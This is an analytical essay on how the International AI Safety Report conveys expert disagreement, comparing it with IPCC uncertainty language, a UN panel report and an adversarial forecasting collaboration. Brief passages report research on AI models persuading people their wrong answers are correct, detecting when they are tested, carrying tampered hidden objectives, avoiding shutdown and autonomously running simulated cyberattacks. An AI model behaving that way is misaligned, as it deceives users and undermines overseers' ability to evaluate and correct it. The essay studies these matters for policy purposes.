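The measured lag depends a good deal on the method. Epoch AI got its four-month figure by counting an open model as having caught up unless the closed model was *significantly* better, and got six months when it required the open model to score higher. The lag also grows every day until the next strong open release. On Epoch AI's scores, Kimi K2.5 was less than six months behind when it came out in late January 2026, because it beat every closed model released before GPT-5. By mid-April the lag had grown to more than eight months, and then Kimi K2.6 overtook GPT-5.

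All these figures may be too low. Epoch AI warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers optimise more for public ones. It also warns that developers of closed models don't always release their best ones. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Doubling Epoch AI's main estimate gives eight months, so "less than one year" is still correct. But an official who reads it as nearly twelve months' notice will probably plan too slowly.

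A short lag between closed and open models supports both sides of the argument. It lowers the marginal risk of an open release if criminals can already misuse a closed model of similar ability. It also gives defenders less time to prepare before the same ability becomes available without monitoring. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. With a lag of four to seven months, open models would have reached that level between August and November, though AISI cautioned that its results did not predict whether open models would repeat those jumps.

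### The choice left to governments

The International AI Safety Report presents as a "question", near the start of the section, whether some open-weight models should face special requirements, such as more rigorous testing before release, or receive special exemptions, for instance from reporting rules. The answer depends on the facts above, but also on how much risk a society will accept in return for wider access, more competition and less corporate control. Even with perfect measurements, two governments could therefore choose differently.

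The International AI Safety Report comes closest to acknowledging this when it discusses models that are not capable enough to be dangerous. It says the benefits of releasing these models may outweigh the added risk, depending on decision-makers' "risk tolerance". This is the easy case, and Seger and colleagues would probably accept that judgement. The section offers no such judgement about the models in dispute, which *are* capable enough to be dangerous.

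Governments have had to choose policies on open models while experts still disagree. The EU's AI Act partly exempts these models, as Kapoor and colleagues note. US officials debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla. The Next Web reported in August that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed models did not cover open ones.

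One sentence in the section does seem to take a side. The International AI Safety Report says that, to avoid catastrophic harm, developers of open-weight models "should not release models without evaluating ..." and should include additional testing because bad actors can remove a model's protections. The report is not supposed to make policy recommendations, but "should not" sounds like one.

The two are compatible if the sentence means that a developer that wants to avoid catastrophic harm needs to test first. The sentence also addresses developers, not governments, so a minister could agree with it and then make testing compulsory, leave it voluntary or pay for it with public money.

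This reading is reasonable, but it makes the sentence less neutral than it looks. Almost everyone wants to avoid catastrophe, so in practice the condition excludes almost nobody. The advice also closely resembles a recommendation by Seger and colleagues, who wanted highly capable models to undergo rigorous risk assessments that consider how others might modify them. Bengio and colleagues' version cites no source and isn't limited to highly capable models, so taken literally it applies to a student who publishes a tiny model for sorting recipes. The claim is much easier to defend if it covers only models that might plausibly be dangerous, although a developer may need to do some testing to identify them.

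## What the report treats as settled, and what its summaries leave out

Most claims in the second edition, like the advice to developers of open-weight models, are not attributed to any group of experts. Bengio and colleagues state many of them flatly, and call other matters unclear or unknown without naming anyone who holds a view. The table sorts their main claims this way, and its last four rows are the disputes covered above.

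| Topic | Settled | Uncertain, no camps named | Disputed among experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | AI can find software vulnerabilities, and criminals use it | Whether attackers or defenders will gain more; whether AI has made attacks worse overall | Whether security measures can stop tampering with advanced models |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Models can give weapons-relevant information | How much AI raises the overall risk | How far practical barriers still hold novices back |
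| Fake content | Criminals use it for fraud, blackmail and sexual abuse | How common and how severe the harm is | Little consensus on how common some of these crimes are |
| Manipulation | AI content can change people's beliefs in experiments | How much it does so in ordinary life | What counts as manipulation |
| Testing before release | Results don't reliably predict real-world performance | Whether weapons-related tests overstate or understate risk | None reported |
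| Alignment (getting AI to behave as people intend) | It is an open scientific problem | Whether current research directions will be enough | None reported |
| Loss of control | Current systems pose no immediate risk | When dangerous capabilities might arrive | How likely and how severe it is |
| Progress | Inputs can technically keep growing until about 2030 | Whether investment will last | Whether AI will greatly speed up AI research |
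| Jobs | Adoption is fast but uneven | Whether AI will create new work on a large scale | The size of long-run effects |
| Open-weight models | Release is irreversible | Whether safeguards can resist tampering | None reported |

"None reported" means only that the writers mention no disagreement. As the case of open-weight models shows, there may still be plenty.

### Whether something happens, and how much

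Much of what the International AI Safety Report treats as uncertain is about the present, including how common AI-enabled blackmail is and whether AI has already made cyberattacks worse. On loss of control, though, the report largely treats claims about present systems as settled and claims about future ones as disputed.

Besides the claim about inputs, the International AI Safety Report predicts that general-purpose AI will "likely" automate a wide range of cognitive tasks, and that risk management will "likely" fail to prevent some incidents. It attributes neither prediction to anyone.

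The International AI Safety Report generally states plainly whether something can happen, but hedges on how often it happens or how much AI contributes. A few well-documented cases are enough to show that scammers can clone a voice and trick an executive into transferring millions, but measuring the total harm takes data that hardly anyone has.

The main obstacle to measuring harm from fake content is that victims often don't report it. In a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% (about 350 people) said someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. That is enough to show that the problem is real, but the survey misses people who don't know such images of them exist. Most other evidence comes from incident databases, which miss frauds that people and institutions are too embarrassed to report.

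It is hard to establish whether AI is causing more cyberattacks, because a rise in recorded attacks could mean that attackers are using AI or that defenders have become better at detecting attacks. In one table, the International AI Safety Report goes further than "uncertain" and grades AI's contribution by type of attack. It rates AI as "very likely" to have contributed to the rise in phishing and deepfakes, but describes its contribution to the theft of data and passwords as limited.

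Whether attackers or defenders will gain more depends partly on decisions people have yet to make, such as who gets access to the best models, so more data about past attacks would not settle the question.

Law and secrecy limit research on AI and weapons. Researchers can't test directly whether AI helps novices build a biological weapon, so they use harmless tasks as substitutes, such as culturing low-risk bacteria, and compare people who have AI with people who have only the internet. Early studies of this kind found little or no effect, but a more recent one by Anthropic found that models without the relevant safeguards helped substantially. There is stronger evidence that AI can supply knowledge. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures, though someone who can explain why an experiment failed may still lack the equipment, regulated materials and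 practical skill to make a weapon.

Uncertainty and dispute are hard to tell apart here. Bengio and colleagues first report that "some experts" think these practical barriers are still a serious challenge for novices. Several paragraphs later, they report that "some experts" think AI makes weapons development somewhat easier than the internet alone does. They never present these as opposing camps, and they are right not to, because a task can become somewhat easier and still be very hard.

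Alignment also fits the rule. In one experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. In another, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. These results show that training can produce behavior developers don't intend, which supports the flat claim that alignment is an open problem, but they are much weaker evidence about how hard it will be to solve.

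The report tends to identify opposing camps of researchers when the answer to a question depends on a definition or on systems that don't exist yet. For example, researchers disagree about where legitimate influence ends and manipulation begins, and no experiment on persuasion could settle that by itself.

The dispute about tampering concerns future systems. Someone who interferes with a model's development might give it a hidden objective, and some people argue that such objectives will be hard to detect in more capable models. Others believe that security measures will be enough. The report cites two sources for the first view and one of the same two for the second. As with loss of control, the number of references is a poor guide to how many experts hold each view.

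### Claims about what AI cannot do

The report states without qualification that test results before release are a poor guide to how useful or dangerous a system will be in practice, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap". This affects how much trust some of the report's other unqualified statements deserve.

Tests often make AI look more useful than it is. In one study, AI slowed experienced programmers down by 19% on complex tasks, though they believed it was speeding them up. In another, models trained to sound warm were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely than the originals to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well on standard benchmarks.

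Tests can also make AI look safer than it is. Outsiders who connected some models to better tools reportedly got more hacking ability out of them than pre-release tests had found.

Saying that a system "cannot" do something is much riskier than saying it "can", because one success shows that it can, whereas a failed test may only show that the testers didn't find the right method. The International AI Safety Report acknowledges how difficult it is to prove that a system lacks a dangerous ability.

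The International AI Safety Report lists five things that "most experts agree" general-purpose AI can do and five that it cannot, without citing a source for the consensus. The "can" list still holds. The "cannot" list includes solving mathematical problems that require novel insight, which is hard to maintain after the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It also includes carrying out multi-day projects independently, which is doubtful now that the best agents can often finish week-long software tasks.

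The summary box in the section on cyberattacks makes a similar claim, that AI systems are automating more parts of cyberattacks but "cannot yet execute them autonomously". The body of the section is more careful. It says that AI systems cannot *reliably* carry out long attacks, and that nobody has reported a fully autonomous attack in the real world.

Two months after the report was published, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK's AISI, reports a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. In these simulations, testers place an AI agent on a mock computer network, where it must find and carry out the whole attack by itself. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that Mythos Preview completed one simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other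 model had failed each time. By June, "cannot yet" was therefore out of date as a claim about what AI can do in a laboratory.

The claim is less clearly wrong about real targets. The journalist Tom Quinn reported that AISI could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems, because it had attacked vulnerable ones. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help. But a real attacker also has to choose a target, get in and stay undetected long enough to do damage.

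The unhedged claim that AI is good at finding vulnerabilities has held up better, partly because Mythos Preview was less of a departure from earlier models at finding them. Epoch AI distinguishes finding a flaw from exploiting it. It combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

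The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 major organisations was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free usage, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on a similar budget. In curl, a heavily audited code library whose maintainers had already used other AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. This suggests AI was already very good at finding flaws before Mythos Preview, as the writers had said in February.

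It is still unclear whether attackers or defenders gain more. Defenders had the first chance to benefit, because Anthropic initially gave the model to selected organisations so they could secure their software. Epoch AI expects that if such abilities became widely available, people would have to fix flaws much faster to avoid a big increase in successful attacks.

What the report treats as settled also changes between editions. Philip Fox, a core writer of the 2026 edition, recalls in *5 Takes on Mythos* that the 2025 edition treated cyber risk as largely hypothetical, while the later one could cite real incidents. He thinks Mythos has raised the risk substantially.

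### From the body to the executive summary

The summary boxes at the start of the sections include most of the disputes, but the three-page executive summary presents only one of them as a dispute.

| Question | In the section or its box | In the executive summary |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Experts disagree about likelihood and severity; some consider human extinction plausible | No disagreement and no mention of extinction |
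| Progress to 2030 | Four scenarios, opposed expectations and "little expert consensus" | The range of outcomes, with no experts |
| Long-run effects on jobs | Two camps and the assumptions that divide them | Two camps without the assumptions |
| Barriers to making weapons | Some experts think they are still significant for novices | "Difficult to assess" |
| AI's effect on cyberattacks so far | Uncertain, because causation is hard to establish | Not mentioned |

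The executive summary uses the word "disagree" once, with "economists" as its subject. Someone who read only the summary could easily conclude that economists are the only experts seriously divided about AI.

That reader would also get a misleading picture of loss of control. The executive summary's entry defines the term, then adds that current systems lack the necessary capabilities but are improving in relevant areas. This makes it sound as if the danger will eventually arrive, and the entry doesn't mention that some experts think it never will. It also leaves out how bad others think it could be. The executive summary says only, in general terms, that some emerging risks "could be severe if they materialise".

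The executive summary reports that economists disagree about jobs but doesn't explain why. In the full section, the prediction of large job losses depends on AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks. The summary replaces this condition with "widespread automation", which is much weaker and which many people might think is already being met.

The omission matters less for AI progress, because policymakers need to know the range of possible outcomes more than who expects each one. But without the phrase about expert consensus, readers can't tell whether experts disagree about the outcome or share the same uncertainty about it.

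The summaries also make some of the evidence sound stronger. In the text on fake content, "one study estimated" that 96% of deepfake videos are pornographic, while in the box, "studies show" it. According to the executive summary, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities "present in real software", but the body says that competition organisers had planted these flaws. Nobody knows how many flaws real software contains, so nobody could calculate what share an agent had found.

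There is a reasonable case for leaving the dispute about loss of control out of the executive summary. The summary is three pages long and can't cover every disagreement in a report of nearly 150 pages. Its list of risks comes under a heading about growing real-world evidence, and there is no such evidence of human extinction. Mentioning extinction would probably also have dominated press coverage, at the expense of harms that are already happening.

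The dispute about jobs stayed in the summary, even though it is also largely about systems that don't exist yet. Lack of space doesn't explain leaving out the dispute about loss of control either, since that entry has 76 words and the one on jobs has 70. Nearly half of the loss of control entry repeats a point from the page before, that models can increasingly tell when they are being tested. A single sentence could have replaced the repetition and said that experts disagree about whether loss of control scenarios are plausible, and that some fear they could end in human extinction.

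## How other assessments state disagreement

If the executive summary included such a sentence, officials would learn that experts disagree, but not how many are on each side or how strong their evidence is. Other assessments of uncertain science convey at least some of this information, though each method has its own problems.

### The climate panel's two scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, uses calibrated language, a fixed set of terms with stated meanings. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) gave that report's writers two scales.

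The likelihood scale gives words for probabilities, so "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. The confidence scale runs from "very low" to "very high" and shows how well founded a finding is. To choose a level, writers grade the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. The two grades form a grid of nine boxes, with confidence rising towards robust evidence and high agreement. Confidence is different from probability, since someone can be very confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads.

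The rules for poorly understood questions are the most relevant to AI. If scientists know little about the processes involved, or can't measure them, the writers should not assign a confidence level. Instead, they should give the two grades (for example, "limited evidence, low agreement") and explain what the answer depends on. They also shouldn't use "about as likely as not" to mean that nobody knows. When the evidence is overwhelming, they can state a finding without qualifiers.

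Mastrandrea and colleagues also tell writers to decide early where they need to describe a range of views and where they should develop a collective one. They warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. One remedy they suggest is for each member to write down their own estimates before the discussion starts.

### How readers misread the words

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested the likelihood scale on 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois. The volunteers read 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report, a few of them altered, and estimated the probability the authors had in mind. Some saw only the words, some could look up the scale, and the rest saw percentages next to each term. The table combines the first two groups under "words only".

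| Term | IPCC meaning | Median reading, words only | Median reading, words and percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | – | – |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 67% | 70% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | – | – |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 33% | 17% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | – | – |

Without percentages in the text, the typical reader did not distinguish "unlikely" from "very unlikely". A quarter of the volunteers thought "very likely" meant less than 70%. Adding the percentages reduced the share of estimates outside the intended range only from 53% to 41%. Some of the confusion about the low-probability terms may come from the sentences themselves, since three of the six contained a double negative, such as "very unlikely" that heat waves "will not continue" to become more frequent.

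*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a follow-up that found the same problem beyond one American campus. It drew almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages, and in all 25 samples, people read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC authors intended. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, only 27% interpreted the terms as the IPCC does, rising to 40% with the numbers supplied. Budescu blames part of this on the scale, because most people use "very likely" for probabilities well below 90%. When he and his colleagues redrew the boundaries to fit ordinary usage, consistency in their British and Australian samples rose from 26% to around 40%.

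In *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022) asked IPCC experts what probabilities the IPCC's terms stood for, and the answers only partly matched its guidance. Of the physical scientists, 81% said they always or very frequently followed the guidance on confidence, compared with 53% of the social scientists, though only about 16 physical scientists answered. A team of computer scientists, economists and ethicists would probably find it at least as hard to keep to a common scale.

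EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, which adapts the IPCC scale for the EU's food safety authority, notes that the research unanimously criticises verbal expressions of uncertainty used alone. Bengio and colleagues predict that AI will "likely" automate a wide range of cognitive tasks but attach no number to the word, so readers have even less help interpreting it than the volunteers who could look up the scale.

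### The UN panel's consensus text

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) is a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly established in 2025. Bengio co-chairs it with the journalist Maria Ressa. Its mandate is to document both scientific consensus and disagreement. It published a preliminary report in July 2026.

That report contains no disagreement about loss of control. The panel writes that as AI systems gain more agency, "the risk of losing control of one or more AI agents grows significantly", and that "reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking". The report never mentions experts who find loss of control implausible, and its list of evidence gaps covers jobs, biological weapons and the environment but not loss of control. It does attribute one related view, that AI-written code will accelerate progress, to "some forecasters",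 but it doesn't mention others who disagree.

A sceptic could accept more of the panel's statement than it seems, because a risk can grow significantly and still be tiny, and the panel doesn't say how large the risk was to begin with. The panel's wording, losing control of "one or more AI agents", also covers much less severe events than the Safety Report's definition, which requires a nearly irreversible loss. The panel therefore made a weaker claim about a broader set of events, but an official who read both texts might conclude that experts had stopped disagreeing between February and July.

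The panel is similarly direct about progress, stating that improvement in AI capabilities "has not slowed down and is potentially accelerating". It describes a single future path, from reasoning models to networks of agents and eventually to self-improving systems. It mentions shortages of energy and data as obstacles, but includes no scenario like the OECD's in which progress stalls.

The passage on jobs is much more informative about disagreement. The panel writes, "Macroeconomic forecasts span an order of magnitude", and gives the numbers. The lowest estimates are that AI will add under 1% to total factor productivity over ten years. Intermediate estimates are that it will raise GDP by 5–7% over the same period. In one full-automation scenario, output rises about tenfold while real wages fall sharply. The panel attributes the spread to different assumptions about adoption and the creation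 of new tasks. Elsewhere it admits that current research "does not allow a clear conclusion about the shape of labour-market effects".

The panel adds in a footnote that, in a large exercise that collected forecasts from economists and others, the vast majority of the disagreement remained when participants considered the same scenario for AI progress. In the panel's words, "the debate is about how labour markets absorb AI, not whether AI advances". This complicates the Safety Report's explanation that economists disagree partly because they make different assumptions about what AI will eventually be able to do. The two accounts may be compatible, because the figures the panel quotes are for 2030 and the Safety Report describes the long run.

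The numbers still need checking, because the main text describes the exercise's median of 1.2% a year as AI's contribution to productivity growth, while the footnote describes it as total productivity growth. If the footnote is right, AI's contribution would be much smaller.

The preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI clearly contrasts the views of two groups of experts in only one sentence, in a box on elections. "Some experts" associate recent cases with AI-enabled interference, while "others contest that characterization". Panel members affirm broad agreement with the text as a whole but don't have to endorse every point. This may explain why the report presents so few opposed views, since 40 people from 37 countries can more easily agree on a range of forecasts than on a description of each other's positions. The report also cites the Safety Report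 and has the same chair, so agreement between the two is weak evidence that either is right.

### Getting opponents to find the point of difference

A survey like the one by Grace and colleagues shows how widely views vary but gives little information about why. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out what divides them and what evidence would change their minds.

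The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an eight-week project in April and May 2023. It involved 11 people sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (roughly, human extinction or the collapse of civilisation) by 2100, and 11 who were concerned. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were specialists suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community.

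The groups read background material, argued online and on video calls, and proposed "cruxes", questions whose answers would shift their forecasts. Their forecasts barely converged. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the disagreement.

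Nor was it mainly a disagreement about whether powerful AI is coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They differed over

- how soon AI would be far more capable than people in every relevant domain;
- how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction;
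- whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for advanced AI; and
- how well society would respond.

The two groups also started from different precedents. The sceptics noted that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group noted that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. The sceptics' median estimate for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, and the concerned group's was 2045.

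These results fit poorly with the Safety Report, which attributes the sceptics' view to limited capabilities and effective monitoring. Most of the sceptics here expected very capable AI but thought catastrophe would be slow, difficult or avoidable. Superforecasters may, though, be a different kind of sceptic from the academics the report cites.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find, by 2030, that AI could do things like replicate autonomously and avoid shutdown, but the Forecasting Research Institute expected the answer to close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap. Such low convergence is not unusual for adversarial collaboration. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participating scholars said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% gave more complicated answers.

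The main limitation is that the organisers recruited people because they disagreed strongly, so the exercise can't show how many experts hold either view or something in between. The forecasts also predate today's AI agents. The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities would change their views more than theory would, and asking them again after the incidents of 2026 would test that.

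### The loss of control sentence in three other styles

In the Safety Report's sentence, some experts think outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible and others think they are not. Under the IPCC's rules, it might become:

> Future AI systems may come to operate permanently outside human control, depending on their capabilities, their propensities and how people deploy them (*limited evidence, low agreement*). If this happened, the harm could be extreme (*limited evidence, medium agreement*).

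The grades are a judgement. "Medium" seems fair for the second sentence because the sceptics' stated reasons concern whether people will lose control, though experts also dispute whether the harm could extend to extinction. This version separates likelihood from severity, as Mastrandrea and colleagues recommend for findings that depend on other findings. Unlike the original, it also lets an official see that the evidence is thin. But it leaves out each side's reasons, and "low agreement" is no clearer than "some" and "others" about how many people are on each side.

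A likelihood term would be worse. The median answer in the survey by Grace and colleagues was 10%, which is on the boundary between "very unlikely" and "unlikely". The typical volunteer in the Illinois experiment would have read either term as one chance in three if it had no percentage beside it.

In the manner of the UN panel's passage on loss of control, the sentence would be:

> The risk of losing control of AI systems grows as they become more autonomous, and reliable methods for keeping control are lacking. The outcome may be catastrophic.

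This is the easiest version to act on, and it points to something a government could fund. It loses the dispute entirely. The panel's passage on jobs offers a better model:

> Estimates of the risk differ by more than a factor of ten. In a 2022 study, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100. In a 2023 survey, the median AI researcher gave a 10% chance that loss of control over AI would at some point cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment.

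A reader now knows how far apart the estimates are, but may overlook that they concern different outcomes over different periods.

The third style adds the spread within a group and the reasons for the split:

Of 661 AI researchers surveyed in 2023, 51% gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment through loss of control, and at least a quarter gave 29% or more. A separate exercise involved 22 people chosen for their opposing views. The sceptics put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, while the concerned participants put it at 20%. Both groups expected very capable AI by then, but they differed over how fast it would arrive, what goals it would have and how well society would respond. Evidence that AI can replicate and avoid shutdown would narrow the gap slightly.

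Only this version gives an official enough information to work out which side she leans towards and what to watch for. It is also several times as long as the original and depends on a survey with a 15% response rate and an exercise with 22 participants. In a three-page summary, most readers would probably remember only one of the percentages.

### Objections to unnamed camps, and the replies

"Some experts" could mean 5% of a field or 60%. If two editions both use the phrase, readers can't tell whether a view gained or lost support between them. Critics also argue that describing a disagreement as two camps makes unequal sides look equal.

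Stating what proportion of experts hold a view requires defining who the experts are, and there is no agreement on that. Machine learning researchers and superforecasters give such different estimates that the choice of group largely determines the result. Surveys of a single group also have problems, because few people respond and the wording of the questions changes the answers.

These are good reasons not to write "30% of experts believe", but weaker reasons to give no figures at all, because a writer can say who answered and how many didn't. Changes in opinion are also easier to measure than levels. If the same people answer the same question every year, a shift in their answers is informative even if they aren't representative.

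Without names, readers can't easily check anyone's expertise or interests, or notice when a view has been misdescribed. The references are supposed to solve this, but they do so poorly for the sceptics on loss of control. But experts who work for AI companies or were nominated by governments may speak more freely if they aren't named. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* data offer a workable compromise, giving each participant's forecasts and camp under an alias.

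A deeper objection to figures is that they can make ignorance look like knowledge. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a die. Suppose one side has a star, three might have one and two don't. The probability of rolling a star is at least 1/6 and at most 4/6, and the gap comes entirely from not knowing what is on three sides. CSET argues that uncertainty about AI risk is mainly ignorance rather than randomness, and that other mathematical methods can express ignorance better than a single probability. In these methods, the lower figure is called "belief" and the upper one "plausibility".

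This is a strong argument against single numbers, but it supports publishing ranges. It also shows that the Safety Report's "plausible" can cover two very different cases: an outcome with a belief of zero and a plausibility of 30%, and one that everybody puts at 15%. Even the IPCC's percentages don't all mean the same thing. Dethier (2023) points out in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports* that they come from two kinds of statistics that define probability differently.

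Reporting how many experts hold a view also risks treating science as a vote. A majority of a field can be wrong, particularly on a question few of its members have studied, and an official who sees that 64% reject a claim may stop reading. The IPCC's grid handles this fairly well because it grades evidence separately from agreement, so a view with few supporters but robust evidence would be easy to spot. A two-camp sentence doesn't look like a vote, but readers may still count the references on each side, six against four on loss of control, and treat the count as a vote.

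Bengio's team could avoid having to define a population of experts by surveying the report's own contributors. If they wrote down their estimates privately before drafting began, as the IPCC's guidance suggests, the next edition could print the spread. The contributors are not a representative sample of AI experts, but readers would know exactly who they were, and the team could ask them the same question again a year later.
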